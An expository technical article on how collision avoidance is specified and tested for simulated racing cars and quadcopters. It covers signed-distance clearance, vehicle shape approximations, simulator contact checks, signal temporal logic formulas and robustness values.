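# Specifying and testing collision avoidance for simulated racing cars and quadcopters

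## The agents, the simulators and the requirement not to crash

Autonomous racing is a field of robotics in which software drives a car or flies a drone around a course as fast as it can. Researchers use it to study control near a vehicle's physical limits, and they develop much of their software in simulation, where crashes do no physical damage. The goal is nearly always to finish quickly without crashing. Finishing time is easy to measure, but "do not crash" is too imprecise to serve as a safety specification, which must state exactly which motions count as safe.

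The *agent* is the vehicle under control. Its *policy* is the rule, often a neural network, that turns the vehicle's observations into commands. The *state*, written x(t), is the set of numbers that describe the vehicle and its surroundings at time t, such as position, speed and heading. The *trajectory* is the state as a function of continuous time over a whole lap or flight. Crashing is a property of trajectories, because the same policy can steer a car safely from one starting point and into a wall from another a few centimetres away. Anyone who calls a policy safe therefore means that it is safe for some set of starting points and conditions, even if they don't state them.

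### A car in a corridor, a quadcopter on a track

The car comes from F1/10, a competition for model cars about a tenth of full size. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, trained neural networks to steer one around a square loop of hallways. Its only sensor is a lidar, a laser scanner that measures the distance to the nearest surface in many directions. A full scan has 1,081 rays, but the networks used between 21 and 61. Ten times a second, the network sets a steering angle of at most 15 degrees to either side based on these readings. The throttle is fixed, so the car has a top speed of roughly 2.4 m/s and cannot brake for a wall. The car's state consists of its position (two numbers), speed and heading. The requirement was that the car never come within 0.3 m of either wall for 7 seconds, and the researchers then tried to prove that the trained networks met it.

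The quadcopter, a drone with four propellers, has a harder task. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone from Delft University of Technology that won a competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. The drone had to fly twice through a course of 11 square gates in order, each with a 1.5 m opening. It took 16.56 seconds and reached 28.23 m/s. In the simulator where the policy learned to fly, the state has 17 numbers: three for position, three for velocity, four for orientation, three for rates of rotation and four for motor speeds. The policy is a small network that takes in 24 numbers about the drone and the next gates and outputs four motor commands. On the real drone it does this 500 times a second, while separate software works out the drone's position from a single camera. Guido de Croon, one of the researchers, explained in Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered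 racing drone outflies the best human pilots* that training left out the camera and gave the network an estimate of the state instead.

Racing is a hard test of collision avoidance because the fastest line runs close to obstacles. A vehicle that can accelerate sideways by at most a can take a bend of radius r at a speed of at most √(a·r). Doubling the radius therefore allows 41% more speed, and a vehicle can take a larger radius through a given corridor by using its full width, from the outer wall to the inner corner and out again. For the same reason, a drone's fastest line runs towards the edges of its gates. An ordinary delivery drone can stay safe by keeping well away from everything, but a racing drone that does this flies slower laps. Bahnam and colleagues trained several policies for the competition and found that the more aggressive ones flew faster laps, while the more conservative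 ones were more reliable. Their most reliable policy succeeded in 88.4% of 43 real flights. The one that won the time trial succeeded in 5 of 7, which is too few flights to estimate its true success rate well. Rivals on the track make the conflict between speed and safety worse. In simulated four-drone races by Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the policies with the fastest laps also crashed most.

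### The simulation loop

A simulator replaces the vehicle with equations of motion and a clock. F1TENTH, the project behind the F1/10 cars, publishes one for anyone to use, and F1TENTH's *Basic Usage Example* gives the whole loop in a few lines of code. It goes round like this:

1. Observe. The simulator computes what the sensors would read in the current state. For the car, this is a list of laser distances.
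2. Command. The policy turns the observation into a command, here a steering angle and a speed.
3. Integrate the motion. The equations of motion give the rate of change of the state, f(x, u), for state x and command u. The simplest method, Euler's, treats that rate as constant for a short time Δt: x(t + Δt) = x(t) + Δt · f(x(t), u(t)).
4. Check for contact. The simulator tests whether the vehicle, in its new state, touches anything.
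5. End or continue. If the car has collided or has finished two laps, the episode is over. Otherwise the loop goes back to the first step.

A *simulation step* advances the state by Δt. F1TENTH's *Base Classes* gives a default step of 0.01 s for the car simulator, and the Delft drone's simulator also uses 0.01 s. Commands are often less frequent than simulation steps. *SkyDreamer* (2025), another drone-racing system, issues 90 commands a second while its simulator advances in steps of 2.2 ms, so each command covers about five steps. The agent in *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing* (Lee, Seno and colleagues, 2025) sends ten commands a second to Gran Turismo 7, a PlayStation game that runs at 60 steps a second.

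The simulation loop produces a series of snapshots, and the trajectory between them has to be inferred. In exchange, the researcher gets speed and repeatability. F1TENTH reports that its simulator runs up to 30 times faster than real time, and because it fixes all random seeds, a crash can be reproduced exactly.

Reinforcement learning uses this loop to produce the policy. After every command, the simulator gives a reward, which is a single number, and a training algorithm adjusts the network to make commands that led to more reward more likely. De Croon told Live Science that the Delft drone learned to fly from scratch and needed "millions of tries". Training aims to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁ and so on are the successive rewards and the discount factor γ, a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With the values that Geles and colleagues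 use (γ = 0.985 and 50 commands a second), a reward one second away counts for about 47% as much as an immediate one.

In this method, collisions matter to the policy only as far as somebody writes them into the reward or into the rule that ends the episode, and designers do this in different ways. Ivanov and colleagues gave their car 10 points for each step without a crash, minus a small penalty for steering, and took away 100 points for a crash, which equals the reward for one second of clean driving. Bahnam and colleagues used a fixed penalty of 10. *SkyDreamer* has no crash penalty, but a crash ends the episode, so the agent loses whatever reward it would have earned afterwards. Penalties for hitting gates had slowed learning there and brought no benefit. In *MuJoCo-Drones-Gym* (2026), a general drone simulator, the reward listed for the racing task increases with gates passed and speed,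 decreases slightly with distance from the next gate, and has no term for collisions. The default reward in the older F1TENTH simulator is the time that has passed, so a policy trained on that alone would do best to avoid the walls and never complete its second lap.

### What "do not crash" leaves open

*SkyDreamer* states its task as flying fast laps through all the gates in order "while avoiding collisions". *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Quadrotor Racing with Random Obstacles* (2026) counts a lap as successful if the drone completes it without collision, and defines the success rate as the share of such laps in ten trials. A requirement to avoid collisions leaves five things undecided: which objects count, what shape the vehicle has, when the rule applies, which disturbances it must hold against, and who is at fault for a contact.

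Specifying which objects an agent must not hit is harder than it looks. The simulator for the Delft drone registers collisions with gates and with the ground. It also ends the episode if the drone leaves a rectangular area or spins faster than 1,700 degrees a second, and a drone can do either without touching anything. The simulator does not register collisions with other drones, and the system had no means of detecting them. In a race with four drones in Abu Dhabi, the Delft drone caught up with the slower ones and flew into one of them. The specification it had trained under did not count that collision as a failure, only the failure of its own flight that followed. Lee and colleagues use separate penalties for touching a barrier, for touching another car and for cutting a corner with at least three tyres off the track. They need the barrier penalty because an agent that optimizes only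 lap time can gain by bouncing off a barrier to change direction quickly.

Simulators also differ in how they account for the vehicle's size. Bahnam and colleagues model their drone as a point, which could pass a millimetre from a gate's frame without hitting it. To compensate, they shrink the simulated gate openings to between 0.40 and 0.55 m, compared with 1.5 m for the real gates. With the smallest opening, the drone's centre must pass within 0.20 m of the gate's centre, both horizontally and vertically. A real drone that extends 0.15 m from its centre would then clear the real frame by at least 0.40 m. This generous margin has to cover every error in the real drone's position estimate. *SkyDreamer* instead adds invisible gates just before and just behind each real one to represent the thickness of the gate and the size of the drone. Car simulators tend to model the vehicle's body directly.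 F1TENTH's *Collision Models*, for example, tests whether two rectangles overlap.

A drone that takes off from the floor starts in contact with the ground, so a rule against ground contact that applied from the first instant would fail every flight. The drone-racing simulator in *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows a grace period of 1.5 seconds, after which an altitude below 0.1 m resets the episode. *SkyDreamer* instead counts a "ground collision" when the drone is less than half a metre up and is also either sinking faster than 1 m/s or tilting by more than 60 degrees in roll or pitch, so one can occur in mid-air. For the Delft drone, ground contact counted only above 2 m/s for five of the six competition policies, and only above 10 m/s for the fastest. How often the simulator checks for contact also matters, because a drone flying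 at 20 m/s covers 0.2 m in a simulation step of 0.01 s. Geles and colleagues let an episode continue after a random tenth of the collisions between drones, because real drones sometimes survive a touch.

A disturbance is anything outside the policy's control that pushes the vehicle off course or corrupts its readings. A policy that never crashes in still air with perfect sensors may crash at once with a worn propeller. Geles and colleagues vary thrust by 10% and mass by 5% during training, and delay commands by up to 40 milliseconds, in which time a drone at 22 m/s travels 0.88 m. Bahnam and colleagues tested each of their policies in 100 simulated flights with every parameter of the drone up to 30% off, and about 90% of the flights succeeded. These simulated crash rates predicted real ones poorly because the simulator did not reproduce the camera system's errors. Similarly, real F1/10 cars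 crashed when a laser ray glanced off a reflective surface and the reading showed open space where there was a wall. A requirement not to crash therefore needs a list of the disturbances it covers, though the list can leave out the one that matters. It also needs to state whether the policy must avoid crashing under every combination of those disturbances or only under most random draws from them. Flying 100 random flights gives evidence about most random draws but cannot establish that the policy is safe under every combination.

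Fault is in question only when the other object is also moving, unlike a pole. The Delft drone hit a slower drone from behind, so it is natural to blame the Delft drone, but a simulator that records only contact will record the same thing against both. Lee and colleagues apply a fixed penalty for any contact with another car, and a second penalty that grows with the square of the difference in speed. Neither depends on which car drove into the other. The agent may also be unable to keep a strict rule of no contact, because a rival that is fast enough and determined enough can always ram it.

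### A drone and a pole

The following case is simple enough to calculate by hand. A drone of radius 0.15 m flies at 20 m/s straight towards a vertical pole of radius 0.05 m. The drone can accelerate at 20 m/s² in any direction.

Seen from above, the drone is a disc moving toward a smaller disc, the pole. The pole's axis is at the origin, and the drone's centre is at (−d, 0), moving toward the pole at 20 m/s. The state consists of two position coordinates and two velocity coordinates. The drone and the pole touch when the distance between the drone's centre and the pole's axis falls to 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20 m.

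The figures are realistic, with some simplification. Live Science gives the size of the Delft drone as about 30 × 28 × 10 cm, and half of the longest side is 0.15 m, the radius of the disc. The corners of the 30 × 28 cm rectangle stick out of the disc, since they lie about 0.205 m from its centre. The speed of 20 m/s is well below the 28.23 m/s that the same drone reached in Abu Dhabi. The acceleration is about twice that of gravity, while the drones of Geles and colleagues reach seven times gravity. The drone in the example can change the direction of its acceleration instantly, whereas a real quadcopter has to tilt before it can accelerate sideways, and its motors need a few hundredths of a second to change speed.

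Four of the five open questions have easy answers here. The pole is the only object, the drone is a disc, there is no wind or sensor error, and any contact is the drone's fault. The fifth question is which moments the rule covers. It should hold at every instant until the drone is past the pole, including those between simulation steps. From 10 m away, a drone that does nothing touches the pole after (10 − 0.20)/20 = 0.49 seconds, or 49 simulation steps of 0.01 s.

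## What counts as a collision: shapes, distances and forbidden states

In the pole example, the drone collides when its centre comes within 0.20 m of the pole's axis. Every collision rule must specify, as this one does, which states count as collisions. These states form the *unsafe set*. The *clearance*, h(x), is the signed distance between the vehicle in state x and the nearest obstacle. It is positive when they are apart, zero when they touch and negative when they overlap. If touching counts as a collision, the unsafe set is the set of states where h(x) ≤ 0.

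Ga and Choi (2026), in *GPU-Accelerated Polygonal Signed Distance Functions for Real-Time Collision Avoidance*, define signed distance exactly. While two bodies are apart, it is the length of the shortest shift that would bring them into contact. Once they overlap, it is minus the length of the shortest shift that would separate them. With several obstacles, the clearance is the smallest of the signed distances. For the drone and the pole this gives

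h(x) = √(p₁² + p₂²) − 0.20,

where p₁ and p₂ are the coordinates of the drone's centre in metres. At 10 m from the pole's axis, h is 9.80 m. If a simulation step puts the drone's centre 0.12 m from the axis, h is −0.08 m, and a shift of 8 cm straight outwards would end the overlap.

A real drone cannot overlap a pole, so signed distances clearly below zero occur only in simulated or planned motion. There they help an optimiser, because an ordinary distance is zero throughout an overlap and so doesn't show which direction leads out. *Efficient collision avoidance for autonomous vehicles in polygonal domains* (2023) describes the purpose of the sign as finding the trajectory with the least penetration when a collision is unavoidable.

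The formula for h does not include velocity, so a drone 1 m from the pole has the same clearance whether it is hovering or flying toward the pole at 20 m/s. In the second case, it is too late to stop or swerve.

### Shrinking the vehicle to a point

The formula subtracts both radii from the distance between the centres, which is equivalent to treating the drone as a point and the pole as a disc of radius 0.20 m. The same method works for any pair of shapes. The obstacle is enlarged to include every position of a chosen reference point on the vehicle at which the vehicle would touch the obstacle. The vehicle then collides exactly when its reference point enters the enlarged obstacle. This enlarged obstacle, called a Minkowski difference, is the set of all points o − b, where o is any point of the obstacle and b is any point of the vehicle, measured from the reference point. *An Efficient Spatial-Temporal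 Trajectory Planner for Autonomous Vehicles in Unstructured Environments* (2022) uses it to reduce the distance between two polygons to the distance between a point and a single set.

Enlargement is exact for a disc because a disc has the same shape at every heading. A car's enlarged obstacles change shape whenever the car turns, so a designer who wants one enlarged obstacle for all headings has to replace the car with a disc. That disc will forbid some safe positions or allow some collisions. For example, a model car 0.48 m long and 0.20 m wide, driving straight down the middle of a corridor 0.40 m wide, has 0.10 m of clearance on each side. The smallest disc that covers the car has a radius of 0.26 m, which gives a clearance of −0.06 m and makes the corridor look impassable. The largest disc that fits inside the car has a radius of 0.10 m. It gives the right clearance while the car drives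 straight, but if the car turns 28 degrees, its corners touch both walls while the disc still has 0.10 m of clearance. A common compromise is to cover the car with a row of smaller discs. Three discs of radius 0.13 m cover this car and leave 0.07 m on each side, which is 0.03 m less than the true clearance when the car drives straight.

Ga and Choi compute the distance between the polygons themselves instead of using discs. In a simulated narrow corridor, their controller got a wheeled robot through in 85 of 100 trials, and the robot stalled in the other 15. Two rival controllers succeeded in 71 and 0 trials, but the controllers differed in more than their geometry, so these figures don't isolate the effect of using exact shapes. The distances were exact only for the shapes that the controller received. The software had fitted lines to laser readings of the walls and thickened each line into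 a rectangle as a buffer.

A quadcopter is flat, so its height depends on its tilt. A box with the Delft drone's dimensions, 30 × 28 × 10 cm, extends 0.05 m above and below its centre in level flight, while the smallest sphere enclosing it has a radius of 0.21 m. When centred in a horizontal slot 0.30 m high, the level box has a clearance of 0.10 m above and below, and the sphere has a clearance of −0.06 m. But if the drone pitches by 60 degrees with its longer side pointing forwards, its half-height grows to 0.15·sin 60° + 0.05·cos 60° = 0.155 m, and it hits both edges of the slot.

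The choice of radius also affects how fast a simulated drone can fly. Fork and Borrelli (2023), in *Euclidean and non-Euclidean Trajectory Optimization Approaches for Quadrotor Racing*, computed minimum-time laps for a drone modelled as a sphere of radius 0.3 m. They shrank the gates to match, so a square gate with a 2.5 m opening leaves a square 1.9 m wide for the drone's centre. On a course with gates and pillars, they varied the distance that the centre had to keep from every obstacle. The lap took 6.055 seconds at 0.2 m, 6.196 at 0.3 m and 7.435 at 0.4 m. The first extra 10 cm added about 2% to the lap time and the next 10 cm added 20%, probably because the larger radius closed some of the gaps between obstacles. The optimiser finds only locally best laps, however. At 0.2 m, its lap for a point mass with the same maximum thrust took 6.091 seconds, which is slower than the drone's lap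 even though a point mass can follow any path that the drone can.

### From points to the whole body

Testing only the corners of polygons can miss a collision. *Real-Time Model Predictive Control of Vehicles with Convex-Polygon-Aware Collision Avoidance* (2025) requires every corner of the car to stay outside the obstacle and every corner of the obstacle to stay outside the car. *Computation of avoidance regions for driver assistance systems* (2019) points out that two rectangles can still overlap in the shape of a cross, with no corner of either inside the other. Before they reach that position, a corner of one must travel through the other for at least the smallest half-length or half-width of the two. For the model car and a wall 4 cm thick, that distance is 2 cm. At 2.4 m/s the car covers it in about 8 ms, so a simulator that tests the corners every 10 ms can miss the collision.

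Ga and Choi's test also covers the cross. For each edge of either polygon, it projects both polygons onto a line perpendicular to that edge. If the projections are separate on at least one of these lines, the polygons are apart, and their distance is the shortest distance from a corner of one to an edge of the other. If the projections overlap on every line, the polygons overlap, and the smallest overlap is the penetration depth.

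Checking only the corners can also give the wrong answer when a polygon moves along a path. Kheterpal, Tang and Jeannin (2022), in *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners*, looked for a formula that determines whether a polygon on a known path will hit an obstacle at a given point. The region the polygon sweeps out is mostly bounded by the tracks of two opposite corners, and the direction of travel determines which two. But these tracks miss part of the region wherever the path changes direction sharply. One of their examples is an aircraft that descends along a straight line to the point (5, −10) and then climbs along another. Suppose the aircraft is a rectangle 4 units wide and 2 high. At its lowest point it covers an obstacle at (5, −10.9), because its bottom edge reaches −11. Yet none of its four corners ever passes below −9 at that horizontal position,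 so a test based on corner tracks would miss the collision.

Kheterpal and colleagues close this gap by testing the whole polygon at each point where the relevant corners change. They prove that the resulting formula identifies exactly the obstacles that the polygon would hit. Their program derived the general formula for an aircraft manoeuvre in 0.57 seconds, whereas an earlier proof for that manoeuvre had taken people hundreds of hours. Their proof assumes that the polygon moves in a plane without rotating. Racing cars turn with the track and quadcopters tilt in three dimensions, so the proof doesn't fully cover either. Their method also doesn't accept circles, so they replace a circle with a hexagon drawn around it, whose corners lie 15% farther from the centre than the circle does.

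Another approach is to keep a single point ahead of the vehicle clear of obstacles. *LACART* (Lopes, Shivam and Paiva, 2026) does this for a 1:43-scale racing car by adjusting the car's commands so that a point at a distance l in front of the axle keeps away from each obstacle. The point is in front because steering moves it sideways at once, whereas the axle changes position only as the car rolls.

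In the model, the car is a disc of radius r_car around the axle, and each obstacle is a disc of radius r_obs. The software keeps the lookahead point at least r_obs + r_car + d_min from the obstacle's centre, where d_min is a safety margin. The axle can be closer to the obstacle than the lookahead point by as much as l, so d_min ≥ l is enough to guarantee that the body is clear. If the calculated position of the lookahead point can be wrong by up to η, the condition becomes d_min ≥ l + η.

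For example, suppose the car's disc has a radius of 6 cm and the obstacle's a radius of 5 cm, with l = 5 cm and d_min = 2 cm. The lookahead point stays at least 13 cm from the obstacle's centre, but the axle could be only 8 cm from it, and the car and obstacle already touch at 11 cm. The axle can get that close only if the obstacle is directly behind the car, and a car that only drives forwards cannot reach that position from a safe start. Its axle approaches an obstacle only while the obstacle is ahead of the axle, and the axle is then at least √(13² − 5²) = 12 cm away, which is beyond the 11 cm contact distance. The condition is sufficient, as Lopes and colleagues say, but stricter than a car that only drives forwards needs.

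Delay adds to the required margin. On the physical car, the position estimate was on average 62 ms old. At 1 m/s the car travels 6.2 cm in that time, which is more than the lookahead distance in the example. A guarantee would have to cover the maximum delay, which can be longer. The car sometimes hit the track boundary when obstacles were in difficult places, which Lopes and colleagues attribute to steering limits and delays.

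Their formula uses squared distances. For the pole it would be p₁² + p₂² − 0.04, which equals 0.05 m² when the clearance is 0.10 m. This expression always has the same sign as h, so it describes the same unsafe set, but its value is in square metres and does not directly give the clearance.

### Where distance gives the wrong answer

Forbidding h(x) ≤ 0 rules out contact with the listed obstacles, which can differ a good deal from what the designer wanted to prevent. A car that slides over a painted line onto flat tarmac touches nothing, and its clearance may be several metres, but the designer probably wanted this to count as a failure or at least be penalised. Treating everything beyond the line as an obstacle is too strict, because h turns negative as soon as one corner of the car crosses the line, and racing drivers routinely put a wheel over it. Lee and colleagues' rule against cutting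 corners applies only when three tyres are off the track, so it depends on the positions of the tyres rather than the outline of the body.

A drone that brushes a gate and flies on enters the same unsafe set as one that hits the frame head-on, though the designer probably cares much more about the head-on crash. The depth of the overlap doesn't reliably distinguish the two, because it depends on how far the drone moved in the last simulation step. Impact speed is a better guide. In The Open Racing Car Simulator (TORCS), the source file *collide.cpp* calculates damage from the speed and angle at which a car hits a barrier. At 20 m/s, its formula gives more than 1,600 times as much damage for a head-on impact as for a scrape at 5 degrees.

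Downwash, the air that a quadcopter's propellers push downwards, can throw a lower drone off course without any contact, for example when the distance h between the two bodies is 0.5 m. The designer probably wanted the lower drone to stay out of this airflow, and could specify that by adding a column of space below each drone to the list of obstacles. If the simulator leaves out the airflow between drones, the lower drone flies on undisturbed and the problem doesn't show up.

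When a drone lands, h falls to zero just as it does in a crash, but the designer doesn't want a gentle landing to count as a collision. With a speed threshold like the one in the Delft drone's simulator, the unsafe set depends on velocity as well as position, so a map of forbidden positions can't describe it.

A car can also roll over while its distance to the walls stays positive. Adding the ground to the obstacles doesn't help, because the tyres touch it all the time, so the designer needs to limit the roll angle. Such a limit would have no effect in F1TENTH's simulator, where the car's state has no roll angle and the car can't tip over. For a quadcopter, banning upside-down flight could be a mistake. Fork and Borrelli computed laps of a vertical figure-eight, and the fastest, at 4.294 seconds, turned the drone upside down in the upper loop. When they described the drone's orientation in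 a way that ruled out turning over, the best lap they found took 4.674 seconds.

A designer can combine such requirements by giving each its own function, positive in permitted states, and taking the smallest value. For a car, these functions could be the clearance, the distance to the track limit, and the maximum roll angle minus the current one. The smallest value stops being positive as soon as the car violates any requirement, but its size means little unless the designer puts metres and degrees on a common scale.

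### How simulators compute contact

F1TENTH's simulator registers a collision between two cars when their rectangles overlap, but it uses the simulated laser scan to test for collisions with a wall. For each beam, it calculates how soon the car would reach the wall at its present speed, and it registers a collision if this time is below a threshold. The function in F1TENTH Gym's *Laser Scan Simulator Models* takes the threshold, the car's speed v and, for each beam, the range r, the cosine of the beam's angle α to the car's heading, and the distance s from the scanner to the car's edge. The time to reach the wall is (r − s)/(v·cos α).

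This test can register collisions that an overlap test wouldn't, and miss some that it would. Suppose the threshold is 0.005 seconds and the car drives straight at a wall at 2.4 m/s. The simulator registers a collision while the car's nose is still up to 1.2 cm from the wall. It also registers one if the car drives parallel to a wall with a gap of 0.5 cm, although the car would never touch it. This is because, on a beam that leaves the car's side at 45 degrees, the time to collision is twice the gap divided by the speed, or 0.0042 seconds, which is below the threshold. A stationary car pressed against a wall doesn't trigger the test, because it isn't getting any closer. The default scan also covers only 269 degrees, so a car could reverse into a narrow post without registering a collision.

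TORCS tests whether any of the car's four corners has crossed the edge of the track. Its programmers warn in a comment that this fails where the edge bulges towards the track, because the side of the car can cross the edge while all four corners are still inside. For a car 4.5 m long on the inside of a bend with a 10 m radius, the side can extend up to 25 cm over the edge. Racing cars also run close to the edge most often on the inside of a bend. After a contact, TORCS pushes the car back onto the track, changes its velocity and lets it drive on, whereas in F1TENTH's example a collision ends the episode. Two simulators that register the same first contact can therefore produce different trajectories after it.

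Simulators take such shortcuts largely to save time. To run 30 times faster than real time with steps of 0.01 s, a simulator must finish each step in 0.33 ms. On Ga and Choi's workstation, a standard exact method took 0.50 ms to compute distances and their gradients for a single vehicle position and 100 obstacles. Detailed meshes, which copy an object's surface with many small triangles, take longer still. Many fast methods also work only for convex shapes, which have no dents or holes. The smallest convex shape around a gate fills in the opening, so a drone that flew through the middle would count as having crashed. The designer therefore has to build the gate from four separate bars.

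Quadcopter simulators can disagree even about a simple pass through a gate. Suppose that a level drone 0.30 m wide flies through a gate with a 1.5 m opening, and that its centre is 0.35 m to the left of the gate's centre. The clearance depends on the model:

| Model of drone and gate | Clearance |
|---|---|
| Point, full opening | 0.40 m |
| Box 0.30 m wide, full opening | 0.25 m |
| Sphere of radius 0.30 m, as in Fork and Borrelli, full opening | 0.10 m |
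| Point, opening shrunk to 0.40 m, as in Bahnam and colleagues | −0.15 m |

Crash rates from simulators with shrunken gates are not comparable with those from simulators with full-size gates, because a flight that clears the real frame by 25 cm can still count as a crash when the gates are shrunken.

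## Writing "never collide" as a formula over time

The clearance h(x) describes one state at a time, whereas a rule against collisions has to cover a whole trajectory. *Signal temporal logic* (STL) is a formal language for statements about signals over time. In STL, "never collide" becomes

□[0,T] (h(x(t)) > 0),

which reads "always, from time 0 to time T, the clearance is greater than zero". The part in round brackets is a *predicate*, a condition on the state at a single moment, and the box is the operator "always". A single instant of contact violates the formula.

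STL has two other temporal operators, which Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback Motion Planning for Stochastic Nonlinear Systems with Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, define as follows:

- ◇[a,b] φ, "eventually": φ holds at some moment between a and b seconds from now.
- φ U[a,b] ψ, "until": ψ holds at some moment between a and b seconds from now, and φ holds from now up to that moment.

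The logical signs ¬, ∧, ∨ and ⇒ stand for "not", "and", "or" and "if … then". The designer can also require the vehicle to reach a goal by adding a clause: □[0,T] (h(x(t)) > 0) ∧ ◇[0,T] goal.

"Until" can put gates in order. One of the simulated tasks of Ma and colleagues sends a point mass to three discs A, B and C, in that order, while it avoids a rectangle O:

(¬B U[0,T] A) ∧ (¬C U[0,T] B) ∧ ◇[0,T] C ∧ □[0,T] ¬O.

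The formula requires the drone to stay out of B until it reaches A, stay out of C until it reaches B, reach C by time T, and never enter O. The same pattern works for gates if A, B and C are their openings, but it accepts a drone that flies through a gate backwards. A designer can prevent that by placing one region just in front of each gate and another just behind it, and requiring the drone to reach them in that order. A second lap is harder to specify because the drone has already reached A and B, so the "until" clauses are already satisfied. The designer can instead nest the visits, as in ◇(A ∧ ◇(B ∧ ◇(C ∧ ◇A))). Two laps of the 11 gates in Abu Dhabi would need 22 levels of nesting.

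### A surveillance flight in one formula

Das, Choudhury and Jagtap (2025), in *Control Barrier Functions for the Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Tasks*, simulate a quadcopter that patrols around a building for 50 seconds. Their formula is

"Never collide" can be one clause of a longer formula, as in □[0,42] ((S ⇒ ◇[6,7] T₁) ∧ (T₁ ⇒ ◇[6,7] T₂) ∧ (T₂ ⇒ ◇[6,7] T₃) ∧ (T₃ ⇒ ◇[6,7] T₁)) ∧ ◇[48,50] G ∧ □[0,50] ¬O. Whenever S holds between times 0 and 42, T₁ must hold at some point 6 to 7 time units later. T₁ must be followed by T₂ within the same window, T₂ by T₃, and T₃ by T₁. G must hold at some point between times 48 and 50, and the last clause requires that O never hold between times 0 and 50.

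Each letter stands for being inside a box-shaped region. The start S and the goal G are the same cube, which runs from 0 to 3 along each axis. The regions to visit, T₁, T₂ and T₃, are cubes of the same size. The building O stands between them and has a 3 by 3 base and a height of 20.

The formula requires that whenever the drone is in the start region during the first 42 seconds, it is in T₁ at some moment 6 to 7 seconds later. In the same way, T₁ must lead to T₂, T₂ to T₃, and T₃ back to T₁. The drone must also be in the goal at some moment between 48 and 50 seconds, and it must never be inside the building during the 50 seconds.

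A drone that starts in S must therefore reach T₁ between 6 and 7 seconds into the flight, T₂ between 12 and 14, T₃ between 18 and 21, and so on. The patrol rule stops at 42 seconds because a visit then requires another by 49 seconds, just before the flight ends.

Only the last clause concerns collisions. The patrol clauses have the form "if … then", so they require nothing of a drone that never enters the regions they mention. A drone could hover just outside S for 48 seconds, then enter the goal and satisfy the whole formula without patrolling. The drone starts in S in the simulation, but the formula doesn't require this. Adding "S at time 0" to the formula would rule this out.

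A formula can also differ from the description beside it. For a wheeled robot in the same paper, Das and colleagues' formula sets a window of 6 to 7 seconds for the first visit, but their text gives 7 to 8. An STL formula determines which flights count as correct, but people can still misread it. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) cites user studies that cast doubt on how easily people can interpret STL.

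### Safety, progress and the parked car

A *safety* requirement is that something bad, such as contact, never happens. A *progress* requirement, which computer scientists call liveness, is that something good does happen, such as reaching a finish line. A single instant of contact is enough to show that a car has broken the collision rule, whatever it does afterwards. But if a car only has to reach the finish eventually, with no time limit, no finite recording can show that it has failed, because it might still finish after the recording ends.

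A parked car satisfies "never collide", so the rule can't distinguish a good racing policy from one that never moves. On clearance alone, the parked car does at least as well as any moving car. If it is 0.20 m wide and stands in the middle of a corridor 1.5 m wide, its clearance stays at 0.65 m, and no car of that width can drive down the corridor with more.

A parked car never collides, so the formula also needs a goal clause with a time limit. Suppose the finish is 30 m away and the car's top speed is 2.4 m/s. The clause ◇[0,15] finish requires the car to finish within 15 seconds, which rules out parking and means averaging at least 2 m/s. A limit of 12 seconds would make the formula impossible to satisfy, since the car needs 12.5 seconds even at top speed. A limit of 10 minutes would let the car wait for most of that time. A tighter limit requires a higher average speed, which leaves the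 policy less room to slow down near walls.

### By how much a trajectory passes or fails

A formula sorts trajectories into those that satisfy it and those that violate it. The *robustness value* adds a number that measures by how much. For a predicate such as h(x(t)) > 0, it is the clearance itself. "Always" takes the minimum over the time interval and "eventually" the maximum. "And" takes the smaller of two values, "or" the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. The robustness value of "never collide" is therefore the smallest clearance over the trajectory:

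ρ = min h(x(t)) for t from 0 to T.

A positive value means the trajectory satisfies the formula, and a negative value means it doesn't. Ma and colleagues also count zero as satisfying it. But zero means touching, so a designer who treats touching as a collision has to require a positive value.

In the earlier example of the drone and the pole, h = √(p₁² + p₂²) − 0.20. Suppose the drone flies in a straight line at 20 m/s for one second, from 10 m before the pole to 10 m beyond it. If its line passes 0.25 m to the side of the pole's axis, the smallest clearance is 0.25 − 0.20, so ρ = 0.05 m. If the line passes only 0.15 m from the axis, then ρ = −0.05 m, and the simulated drone overlaps the pole by up to 5 cm.

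The robustness value depends only on the worst moment, so it does not measure the rest of the run. The drone that misses the pole by 5 cm has less than 10 cm of clearance for only 17 milliseconds and spends nearly all of its flight metres away from anything. Another drone might fly 6 cm from a long wall for the whole second. Its robustness value is better, at 0.06 m, even though a gust at any moment could push it into the wall.

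A formula with several clauses can also mix units, as metres and degrees did for the car that might roll over. If a car has 0.10 m of clearance at its closest and stays at least 0.5 m/s below a speed limit, the formula's value is the smaller margin, 0.10, which is the clearance. If clearance is measured in centimetres instead, the margins are 10 and 0.5, and the value becomes 0.5, which is the speed margin.

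Using the same unit everywhere doesn't solve the problem. If the goal clause measures distance to the finish, a car parked 30 m away has a value of −30 m. A car that reaches the finish but overlaps a wall by 5 cm on the way has a value of −0.05 m. Maximising robustness would therefore strongly favour the car that collides.

### Smoothed and averaged values

Gradient-based optimisers have trouble with an exact minimum because its gradient depends only on the worst moment and jumps when a different moment becomes the worst. *STL-Based Motion Planning and Uncertainty-Aware Risk Analysis for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Silano, Afifi and colleagues, 2026) plans flights in which a drone hands a tool to a worker on a power line. It expresses obstacle avoidance, timing and the worker's comfort as STL clauses, and replaces the exact robustness value with a smooth approximation.

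A common smooth substitute for the minimum of the sampled clearances h₁, h₂, … is −(1/k)·ln(e^(−k·h₁) + e^(−k·h₂) + …), where k sets how sharp it is. For the flight that misses the pole by 5 cm, sampled every 0.01 s, the formula gives 0.050 m with k = 100 per metre, but −0.031 m with k = 10, which wrongly indicates a collision. The substitute never exceeds the true minimum, so a positive result guarantees clearance at every sample, but a low k rejects some safe flights. A high k is accurate but makes the result depend on a single moment again. Ma and colleagues avoid the choice by adding variables to the optimisation that represent the minimum exactly through smooth constraints.

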